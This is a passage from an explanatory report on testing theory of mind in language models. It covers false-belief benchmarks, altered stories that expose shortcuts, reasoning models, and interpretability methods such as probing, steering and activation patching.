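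Street and colleagues also calculated the adult figures by checking whether the majority answer to each statement was correct, rather than by averaging individual adults' scores. If 60% of adults judged each statement correctly, the majority would score 100%. GPT-4 did not differ significantly from this majority overall, which is a harder standard to meet than a typical adult's score.

### What newer studies add

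Most of these results come from a few closed models that their developers have since replaced. Trott and colleagues instead tested 41 models with downloadable parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used 192 passages, made from 12 moved-object scenarios in 16 versions each. Half the passages involved a false belief and half a true one, so a model following a rule such as "name the first hiding place" would score 50%.

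Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, while people in an earlier experiment with the same passages scored about 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Once size was taken into account, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning reliably predicted accuracy.

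The models tested came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and many were small, so these figures do not describe the strongest systems. They matter to anyone who wants to use a small open model, because GPT-4's success does not show that a smaller model can track a character's knowledge. Trott and colleagues also found that no model's probabilities fully accounted for how people's answers changed with the character's knowledge. They conclude that the statistics of language, as these models have learned them, explain only part of the human pattern.

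*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a much wider range of problems. The researchers gave 22 models a benchmark of 8,513 items in 46 tasks. They presented each four-option item five times with the options in different orders, so that a model could not gain from favoring one position. Models from the Llama 2 series, released in 2023, scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

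The older kinds of task have become too easy to distinguish between models, with average accuracy on most items between 90% and 100%. Models did worse on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones, and some of the new tasks, including one about harmful intentions, were considerably harder. Models did worst on perception tasks, which require working out what someone else can see from where they stand. Median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models were systematically choosing a wrong answer, perhaps because they described the scene from the wrong point of view. Such a mistake would matter in a false-belief story where the reader has to work out whether Sally could see the box.

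GPT-5.1's overall score could be inflated, because it helped write the items and the researchers reviewed any on which its answers differed from those of human annotators. Any advantage was not decisive, since the open model Qwen3-235B did about as well. The researchers also told the models to give only the letter of the answer, so the overall scores may understate what a model can do when it writes out its reasoning.

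*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaced stories with games in which the model has to anticipate an opponent. In one, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the player's choices and to how the player is likely to respond. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 averaged a far lower payoff, 18.5, but matched people with 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

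The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at three levels of depth. GPT-5 adapted to each and did better than the human players. A player could succeed in such games by repeating whatever had been rewarded, so Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to the choices. Some of these learned only from rewards, and others also represented the opponent's expectations. The team reports signs that the language models reasoned about the opponent, though these signs varied considerably between developers and model sizes. The study's 2,099 artificial players were repeated runs of models from only four families, so the large number makes the estimates for those models more precise but provides little evidence about other models.

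The games add evidence that some models can act on a prediction about another player, which answering a question about Sally does not require. They do not test false beliefs directly, and a model that outguesses an employer might still misread a story about Grace. The newest frontier models in these studies, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, date from 2025, so anyone who wants to use a frontier model released in 2026 as a moral judge will have to test it with new stories. Because the classic tasks have become so easy, its errors on the controls will probably be more informative than its overall score.

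## Altering the stories to find shortcuts

Kosinski's true-belief controls are examples of a *perturbation*, a small change to a test story that either changes the right answer or leaves it the same. If the popcorn bag labeled "chocolate" is made of clear plastic, Sam can see the popcorn, so the right answer to what she thinks is inside changes from chocolate to popcorn. If the bag is just a different color, the answer should stay the same. A model that still answers "chocolate" when the bag is clear has failed to account for what Sam can see, and a model whose answer changes with the color is responding to an irrelevant detail. Testers need both kinds of change because a model that changes its answer after any edit will sometimes be right by luck.

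### Ullman's eight alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) wrote four altered versions of each of two stories from tests that GPT-3.5 had passed in the first version of Kosinski's study. One story was about Sam's bag, and in the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. Ullman then gave GPT-3.5 two unfinished sentences about each story and recorded the probability it gave each possible next word. The first sentence was about what the character believes. The second was about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, or, in the other story, where John will look for the cat.

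The last two columns give the probability of "chocolate" or of the cat's first location. These answers are correct only in the original stories.

| Version | What the character should think | Belief sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bag story | chocolate | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | nothing in particular | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that it is popcorn | popcorn | 97% | 81% |
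| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| Original cat story | first location | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | second location | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | second location | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | second location | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark | second location | 99% | 54% |

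GPT-3.5 gave the highest probability to the right word in only one of the 16 altered sentences. When the bag was transparent, it still predicted that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate, but it correctly favored "popcorn" as the food she loves eating, with a probability of 58%.

In one version, a trusted friend tells Sam to ignore the label, and the story says that Sam believes her. GPT-3.5's answers were almost the same as for the original story. In a more extreme version, Sam put the popcorn in the bag and wrote the label herself. Ullman found that the label had a strong effect whenever the character read it near the end of the story.

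John should be able to see the cat when it is in a transparent box or sitting on top of an ordinary one. GPT-3.5 still predicted that he would look in the cat's original location, even when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room. It made the same mistake when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out.

The alteration that adds the least to the story is asking about Mark, who put the cat in the box and so should look for it there. Ullman reasoned that a model might have learned from many Sally stories that people look for things in the wrong place, and would then give the same answer for both men. GPT-3.5 did, assigning a 99% probability to the wrong answer about what Mark thinks.

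Some of these items are ambiguous. If Sam cannot read, nobody can tell what she thinks is in the bag, so neither popcorn nor chocolate is correct, although 98% for chocolate is too high. The altered cat stories also still say that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is awkward in the version where Mark has phoned to tell him.

An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that GPT-3.5 got both sentences about the transparent bag wrong. Ullman later traced the second error to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which should have made no difference but made chocolate the more likely word again. A tester who tries each alteration in only one exact wording can therefore mistake a formatting effect for a failure to understand what Sam sees.

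### Stress tests on six datasets

Ullman published one story for each change. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied his changes across Kosinski's stories to produce 183 questions. They also used five other datasets and tested 15 models in all. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.

The table compares GPT-4 with a rule that always gives the most common answer in the dataset. The figures in brackets are story accuracy, which counts a story as correct only if every answer is right.

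| Dataset | What the questions are about | GPT-4 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle COPA | feelings and motives of animated shapes | 94% | 52% |
| SocialIQa | motives and reactions in everyday situations | 79% | 36% |
| ToMi | computer-generated moved-object stories | 70% | 56% |
| Epistemic reasoning | what follows from "John knows that Ann thinks..." | 43% | 63% |
| Adv-CSFB | Kosinski's stories with Ullman's changes | 75% (57%) | not given |
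| FauxPas-EAI | tactless remarks | 74% (27%) | 55% (30%) |

Models tended to do better on older datasets, perhaps because newer ones are harder or because the models had more opportunity to train on the old ones. To check for an effect of training, Shapira and colleagues compared the models' performance on the public SocialIQa questions and on a set that its creators had kept secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well on both, but the team considers this inconclusive because the models could still have trained on similar examples.

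The averages also hide large differences between types of question. GPT-3.5 scored 70% on ToMi as a whole but 46% on its false-belief questions, which is close to chance.

GPT-4's results on the altered moved-object stories varied even more. It was right 97.5% of the time on the unaltered stories and 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move. Its accuracy fell to 68.8% on questions about the other character and to 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. An earlier model, davinci-002, did better on those last three changes, with 93.8%, 66.7% and 71.4% respectively. This may be because it named the object's real location more often, which is the right answer in all three. That would not explain why newer models did better than older ones when someone had told the character about the move, even though the real location is correct there too.

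A model answering at random would sometimes be right, so to score zero, GPT-4 must have been systematically choosing the answer to the original story. Shapira and colleagues give an example of ChatGPT making the same mistake after a simpler change. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT replied that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring. Nothing in the story suggests that she missed it, but in the usual version she would have left the room.

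One of the study's comparisons probably exaggerates the problem. Davinci-003 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but 21% on a set of reworded ToMi stories, even with the second-order questions excluded. The 21% matches the share of stories on which the model answered every question correctly. It answered 61.6% of the individual first-order belief questions correctly, so much of the drop may come from stricter scoring.

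### Possible shortcuts and their controls

Researchers have proposed several shortcuts to explain such errors. Each can produce right answers on a standard test, and each needs its own control.

| Shortcut | Why it can work on a standard test | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar template: recognize the plot and give its usual answer | Most published stories involve a false belief | Keep the plot, but let the character stay in the room or see the object |
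| Last-mentioned item: name whichever place or object came last | The story often ends with the character reading the label | Mention the other item last, or vary how much happens after the move |
| Word overlap: choose the answer that shares words with the nearby text | "Reads the label" leads to the word on the label | Reword the story so that the overlap favors the wrong answer, or ask without answer options |
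| Cue verb: treat "thinks" as a sign that the character is mistaken | Questions about false beliefs often use it | Ask with both "thinks" and "will look" in true- and false-belief stories |
| Shared ignorance: give everyone the absent character's belief | The question is usually about the absent character | Ask about the character who moved the object |
| Every detail counts: assume that a label matters because the story mentions it | In the standard story it does | Add a label that the character cannot read |
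| Surprising ending: prefer the less obvious continuation | A mistaken character makes a better story | Use stories in which everyone is right |

Shapira and colleagues suggest the last two explanations. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may favor surprising continuations. Training a model to be helpful may also lead it to treat everything in the user's text as relevant.

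There is good evidence that models use the cue verb as a shortcut. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) found that the effect of "thinks" reported by Trott and colleagues appears even when the character knows where the object is. Ullman's figures are consistent with this, since in all eight altered versions GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a higher probability after "believes" or "thinks" than in the other sentence.

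Rivière and Jones studied two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, at several stages of training. They also asked about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. Olmo2 13b's answers about this character still changed with what the other character knew and with the use of verbs such as "thinks". This is a milder form of the mistake GPT-3.5 made about Mark.

Word overlap can also come from the answer options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes an "option matching shortcut", in which reasoning models sometimes chose an option through superficial matches instead of deducing the answer from the story. A tester can check for this by asking the same question with and without the options.

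A single wrong answer rarely shows which shortcut, if any, a model used. If a model answers that Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn, it may be following the familiar template, repeating the last-mentioned item or treating the label as necessarily relevant. It may also have used no shortcut and failed to infer that Sam can see the popcorn.

### Changing one element at a time

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for separating these explanations. SCALPEL takes a story that a model fails and explicitly states one of the inferences a reader has to make. If accuracy rises, the model was probably not making that inference by itself.

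In one of Pi and colleagues' stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. To answer correctly, a reader has to infer that Anna can see through the container, that she looks at it while reading the label, and that she recognizes what she sees. They wrote versions that stated each of these inferences. They used 14 scenarios and collected 20 answers per scenario from each model, swapping which food was in the container and which was on the label.

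| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" (starting version) | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
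| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining what "transparent" means did not help either model. Saying that Anna looked at the container raised accuracy, but left it below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 succeeded most of the time only when the story also said that she recognized the contents.

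Pi and colleagues added the last two versions to rule out other explanations for that success. One is that the longer text may have weakened the label's influence by putting more words between the label and the question. But GPT-4 scored only 27% on the version in which Anna recognizes what the label says, which is just as long. Another is that mentioning any mental state may have prompted the model to consider Anna's point of view. In the final version, she "visualizes" the contents, which raised accuracy to 56%, still far below 90%. This second control is weaker than the first, because someone who has just read "jam" might well visualize jam.

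The team concludes that GPT-4 was not relying only on superficial patterns, because the version it passed was no closer to the standard stories than the versions it failed, and GPT-4 improved in nearly every scenario. Given that Anna recognized the ice cream, GPT-4 could usually work out what she wanted, but it lacked the commonsense inference that someone who looks at something knows what it is.

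That distinction is useful, but the successful version leaves the model much less to infer. It states that the character recognizes the contents, which is a mental state and most of what a test of theory of mind should require the model to work out. Pi and colleagues accept that such inferences are arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and describe GPT-4 as more sophisticated than a pattern matcher but less robust than a person. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the same help, so it must have had other difficulties too.

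In a moral story, this could lead a model to mistake a murder for an accident. If Grace looks into a clear jar labeled "sugar" that holds the blue pellets she uses every week to kill rats, a reader will assume she knows what they are. A model that relies on the label instead would excuse her.

### What a failure on an odd story shows

Ullman called his changes trivial because children can understand that people see through glass and learn from what others tell them. Strachan and colleagues point out that researchers have often assumed such changes would not bother people. But when Strachan's team gave altered stories to people, they also did relatively poorly with the transparent container, according to Pi and colleagues. A strange story can mislead people, who may wonder why it mentions a false label if Sam can see the popcorn, and decide that the label must be important. Testers should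 therefore give the same item to people before counting a model's answer as a failure of theory of mind.

Human errors do not excuse every model error. GPT-4's score of 0% on some of the altered stories would be hard to attribute to ordinary careless reading, and the question about Mark contains nothing strange. People and models may also fail the same item for different reasons, and SCALPEL could test both for this.

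Researchers also disagree about how much a failure should count against many successes. Ullman compares the question to testing whether a machine can multiply. If it answered 100 problems such as 5 × 5 correctly but failed completely on 213 × 261, we would suspect that it had memorized the easy answers, not conclude that it was 99% of the way to multiplication. He thinks that failures should outweigh average scores for the same reason, and that researchers should start by assuming that a model has no theory of mind.

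The comparison works less well if the hard problem demands something besides multiplication. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong in her head because she loses track of the digits. Similarly, an altered story can add other demands, so a model that fails it may still be able to track beliefs. Pi and colleagues make this point about models, and Bloom and German made it about three-year-olds. Shapira and colleagues take the stricter view that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, a standard that many adults would not meet either.

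Failure on an altered story does show that a model's success on the standard story does not generalize to this kind of change. That may be all someone needs to know when deciding whether to use the model as a moral judge. If it misreads what people can see, it will misjudge some of them, whether the error comes from a gap in its theory of mind or in its common sense.

Success is harder to interpret. Kosinski argues that if models pass the tests, we must either accept that they have theory of mind or admit that the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejects that choice because people judge minds partly by how they think the behavior came about, and we have reason to think that children and language models work differently. The same test could therefore be valid for a child but not for a model that has read vastly more text. His position is reasonable, but it means that right answers alone could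 not settle whether a model has theory of mind. We would also need evidence about what happens inside the model.

He also declined to provide a program to generate more variations, because developers could train their models on its output until they passed, and no one would know what the models had learned. He admits that publishing his stories has probably created the same problem for later researchers.

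### Reasoning models on new versions

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a new story for each of Ullman's changes, to avoid stories that models might have memorized. In several, a shoe enthusiast called Jake finds a shoe box that contains toys. They tested the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude without reasoning, because users can switch it off.

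The models correctly answered most of the altered stories that GPT-3.5 had failed, including those with the illegible label and the trusted friend. Excluding the two hardest stories, Claude got full marks on the ten remaining questions with reasoning and averaged 70% without it. In one story, Jake puts the toys in the box and writes the shoe label himself. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label over his own memory. It corrected itself when asked why, and received half marks.

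De Haan's team concludes that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. The correction fits that view. But the comparison used only ten questions and generous scoring, so it can show that reasoning probably helps but not by how much.

Every model failed the story in which Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude's reasoning summary called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. In the transparent-container story, Lin moves the flower from a clear bag of water to an aquarium. GPT-5 got half marks on it and the other models got none. The researchers suggest that these stories require a reader to picture the scene, which people do so easily that they overlook how much it helps.

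Claude's summary also fits the familiar template, though de Haan and colleagues doubt that explanation. The wording may also have contributed to the mistake. In Ullman's cat story, John looked around the room, but in the new story Adu only enters it. A reader could reasonably think Adu would walk straight to the chest. Without people's answers for comparison, it is difficult to say how serious the models' mistake is.

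ParaphrasedToMi, a larger benchmark that rewords ToMi's stories, provides stronger evidence that reasoning models overuse the template. De Haan and colleagues reprint the scores that another team collected from slightly older models.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% |
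| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to nearly perfect, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell by more than half, so its average stayed at about 64%. The model had mostly become more likely to say that the character was mistaken, which would have looked like a great improvement in a test that used only false-belief stories. This trade-off is not inevitable, since OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs with more effort and stayed above 95% on false ones.

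*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports, by contrast, that reasoning models had no consistent advantage over others on theory-of-mind tasks, and that long deliberation sometimes made their answers worse. The two studies can both be right if reasoning helps a model ignore a misleading label but also gives it more chances to infer a false belief that the story does not contain.

### Generated stories

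Changing a familiar story leaves most of it intact. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) instead generated new stories with a program called StorySim. The tester fixes a few key events, and the program fills in the rest at random. In the simplest type of story, Bob and Alice meet in a room. Bob sees Alice leave for a second room, and she later moves to a third without his knowledge. The model has to say where Bob thinks she is.

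GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 scored 100% on the Sally story. On random stories of the same length (five events), they scored 75% and 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on longer StorySim stories, so the format is not too confusing for people.

Getachew and Saparov also used the program to test whether models simply name Alice's last-mentioned location. They varied how many events separated the move that Bob saw from the one he missed. This should have affected accuracy if models used the shortcut, but the researchers found no significant evidence of such a bias. When models named a wrong room, it was most often the one where the two characters had first met. The reasoning model o3-mini was the best of the six they compared on first-order questions and the worst on second-order ones, where it made this mistake far more often than GPT-4 or R1.

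Other wrong answers had less to do with beliefs. GPT-4 often replied that the story did not contain enough information, even though the instructions said that it did. R1 sometimes went over the events again and again until it ran out of space. Both count as errors, but neither shows that the model attributed the wrong belief, so a tester should report them separately from belief errors.

In an updated version of the study, Getachew and Saparov paired each second-order belief question with a factual question that had the same answer. The belief question asks where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and the factual question asks where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Each story had 100 events. All the models, including GPT-5.4 and the Qwen 3.5 family from 2026, did far worse on the belief questions. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released years after GPT-4, was only nine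 percentage points better on them.

This suggests that the models could follow the events but had trouble working out who knew about them. However, the factual question is also easier because it specifies which moment to look for. For the belief question, the model has to find that moment itself, as it would to work out what Grace knew from a long witness statement.

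## Looking for belief tracking inside the model

Ullman's view that right answers cannot settle whether a model has theory of mind depends on what "having" it means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two standards. *Behavior-matching* requires a model to infer the same mental states as people do from the same evidence. *Computation-matching* also requires it to infer them in the way people do.

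### Matching people's answers or their computations

Behavior-matching is the easier standard to apply. It works for any model that answers questions, even if its developers keep its internals secret. It also doesn't require researchers to know how people attribute mental states, which psychologists still dispute. Some think people have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and reason backwards from an action to its causes. Others think people imagine what they would do in the same situation, or go straight from visible features to a mental state. Right answers may also be all that a user wants from a model.

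The case for computation-matching is that nobody can test every situation in which theory of mind matters. Hu and colleagues extend Ullman's comparison with multiplication by imagining a program that adds the correct answer to a lookup table whenever it gets a problem wrong. Its score keeps rising even though it never learns to multiply. Training a model on published test stories could likewise raise its score without giving it theory of mind.

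They also imagine a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which a child or an animal shows that it recognizes its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. The robot's success would not make the test useless for children, which illustrates Ullman's reply to Kosinski.

On this view, the mixed results need not conflict. Most of the favorable evidence, such as Kosinski's, shows that models often give the same answers as people. Most of the unfavorable evidence comes from altered stories, which researchers use to argue that models reach those answers differently from people. Hu and colleagues prefer the computational standard. Even someone who only wants a reliable moral judge has reason to care how a model reaches its answers, because real cases will differ from the ones they tested.

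Altered stories give only indirect evidence about a model's computation, since a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Looking inside the model is more direct, but Hu and colleagues warn that researchers still have to decide which computation would count as theory of mind. So far, researchers have mostly asked whether a model represents a character's belief at all and uses that representation to answer questions, which is a more modest question than whether models work like people.

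### Training a probe to read a belief

A model represents each token of a story as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Each of the model's many layers updates these numbers, using components called attention heads to bring in information from earlier tokens. By the end of the story, the activations could therefore contain information about what a character believes.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a character's belief, from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on stories from a benchmark called BigToM. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk to the end of each version and labeled it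 twice, once for whether Noor would believe it and once for whether it was true.

| Statement | Noor saw the swap | Noor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Noor: true; fact: true | Noor: false; fact: true |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | Noor: false; fact: false | Noor: true; fact: false |

The two labels differ only when Noor misses the swap, so training a probe requires false-belief stories, just as testing a model does.

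Zhu and colleagues gave these texts to Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they fitted a formula that estimates the probability that the label is "true":

P(true) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the head's list of activations, w gives each number in the list a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then tested the probe on examples they had not used for training.

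A probe could tell from many of the attention heads whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work by Bortoletto and colleagues found that such belief representations are more reliable in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

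### Steering shows whether a direction can change the answer

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but because researchers train the probe, it can pick up information that plays no part in the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

*Steering* does this by pushing the activations along a chosen direction. Zhu and colleagues took directions from the weights of their probes and added a multiple of each to the most informative heads. One direction came from a probe trained on both labels at once, and pointed toward "Noor thinks this is true, but it is false". They compared it with random directions, in case any disturbance would have the same effect. These are Mistral-7B's scores on questions about what the character believes:

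| Steering | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Toward "Noor thinks this is true" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Toward "Noor thinks this is true, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering toward "Noor thinks this is true" made almost no difference, even though a probe could read her belief from some attention heads. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about the facts overpowered it. Steering along the combined direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs but lowered it by ten points on true ones, partly because the model gave more unusable answers.

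Mistral-7B also got both versions of a story right far more often, so steering must have done more than make it say that characters are mistaken. The evidence from the other steered model, DeepSeek-7B, is weaker. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, but the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. That looks more like o3-mini's trade-off between false and true beliefs.

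Steering along the same combined direction also had some effect on other tasks, so the representation is not entirely specific to one kind of question. When Mistral-7B had to infer a belief from the character's actions, steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 38% but lowered it on true beliefs from 91% to 73%.

Steering can also push activations to values the model would never produce by itself. A changed answer then shows only that the direction can affect the answer, not that it normally does.

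### Patching and the "lookback" mechanism

In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two texts that differ in a controlled way, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this can mislead because the copied activations may contain more than the researcher intended or may not fit their new context, or because the model may be able to reach the same answer another way. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that results can vary substantially with the choice of method and measure.

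*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to work out how Llama-3-70B answers questions about beliefs. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first.

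When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. This is unsurprising, because the model had already found the answer by then. But when they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The copied activations apparently represented something like "the first drink", which was tea in the second story but beer in the first.

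Prakash and colleagues conclude from this and similar experiments that the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for coffee. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model matches their marks with the stored ones and retrieves "second drink". It then uses that reference to find the word "coffee". The researchers call each retrieval a *lookback*.

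If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, another lookback brings in information about her, and the model can then output what Bob believes is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues have only tentative evidence about what exactly this lookback retrieves.

This is good evidence that the model follows a systematic procedure on these stories, since a memorized answer to a familiar plot would not explain why it said "beer". However, the main stories are less demanding than the Sally test. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea, so nobody holds a false belief. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see, so the model does not have to supply that principle. Prakash and colleagues found similar patterns on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all the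 same experiments on its stories.

The lookback study also covered only models that could already do the task, and only examples that the model answered correctly. When told who could see whom in the story, Llama-3-70B answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Lookbacks may therefore explain how a large model succeeds without explaining why a smaller one fails.

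### Keeping Anna's belief apart from the facts

A model that answers questions about false beliefs also has to keep them separate from the truth. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated where in the model this happens. They gave models texts saying that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, then had them complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the actual color. In other texts, the model had to infer the belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna paint it, so Carol should think the cup is blue.

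Steele and colleagues varied the order of the sentences to rule out the shortcut of answering with the last-mentioned item. Some models needed a few worked examples before they could answer about both the belief and the facts. These examples were worded differently from the test items so that the model could not answer by copying a pattern.

To intervene, the researchers searched for a *subspace*, a small part of the activations that controls the answer, and swapped only that part between two runs. If Anna believes the cup is blue in the first text and red in the second, swapping the right subspace makes the model answer "red" about the first. The study covered open Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

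They found one subspace that holds the color and called it the *value slot*. It does not seem to distinguish beliefs from facts. A subspace found using questions about beliefs had about 87% to 95% of its usual effect on questions about reality, and vice versa. In the versions of the models without instruction tuning, a subspace found using stated beliefs had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on inferred beliefs, and vice versa.

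Another part of the activations, at the end of the question, separates the belief from the facts. Steele and colleagues call it a *router*, and the model uses it to select which version of the color to report. To check that the router does not itself contain a color, they copied it from a text about another object in a third color. When asked only what color the cup is, the models usually gave the real color, red. After the researchers copied in the router for beliefs, the answer changed to blue, the color Anna believed the cup to be. Copying in the router for reality changed answers about Anna's belief to red. Both swaps worked in 100% of cases, and the third color never appeared.

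Each router had little effect on the other's task. To check whether the models normally use them, the researchers also removed them without copying in anything else:

| Model | What the question is about | Accuracy before | After removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | the real color | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 60% | 0% |
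| Qwen2.5-7B | the real color | 77% | 2% |

Removing a random part of the same size had little effect, so it is unlikely that the patching worked only by exploiting a route the models don't ordinarily use. However, a different control failed in Qwen, where copying in the belief router sometimes disrupted answers that were already about a belief. Steele and colleagues attribute this to a slight mismatch between the texts they copied from and those they copied into.

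The study also shows that a probe can find information at a place where that information does not control the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the color words perfectly distinguished a believed color from a real one, but the value slot at the same place did not carry that distinction. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

### Small models fail, but partly because of the prompt

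Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably work out what Carol thinks, while three with 7 billion could. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or last. That suggests it often relied on the order of events.

Ability explains only part of the boundary, since Qwen2.5-3B again scored 87% after four worked examples, and the order no longer mattered. The examples did not help it separate Anna's belief from the real color, and its answers about her belief got worse. On that harder task, the separation fails in the 3-billion-parameter model and appears in the 7-billion-parameter one, though Steele and colleagues tested no sizes in between.

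A similar caution applies to second-order beliefs. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of questions about them correctly without instruction tuning and 94% with it. But the untuned model reached 100% when a prompt walked it through the steps. Steele and colleagues conclude that the untuned model could carry out the right computation but didn't start it without that prompt. This may help explain why van Duijn's team found that instruction-tuned models did much better than others on their tests.

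*Mechanist* (2026) also suggests that models acquire belief tracking before instruction tuning. Mechanist, an AI system for studying other models, found two separate groups of attention heads for different belief states, which emerged gradually during the first stage of training. Adjusting these heads improved answers about beliefs but made between 1.1% and 1.4% of previously correct answers wrong. This agrees with Steele and colleagues' finding that models use separate components to keep beliefs apart, though nobody has shown that the two studies found the same components.

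### Theory of mind without claiming a mind

Developers often train assistants not to claim that they are conscious. This training might also have made models worse at theory of mind, because people use some of the same abilities to think about their own minds and other people's. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this by using steering to weaken the effects of safety training in Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

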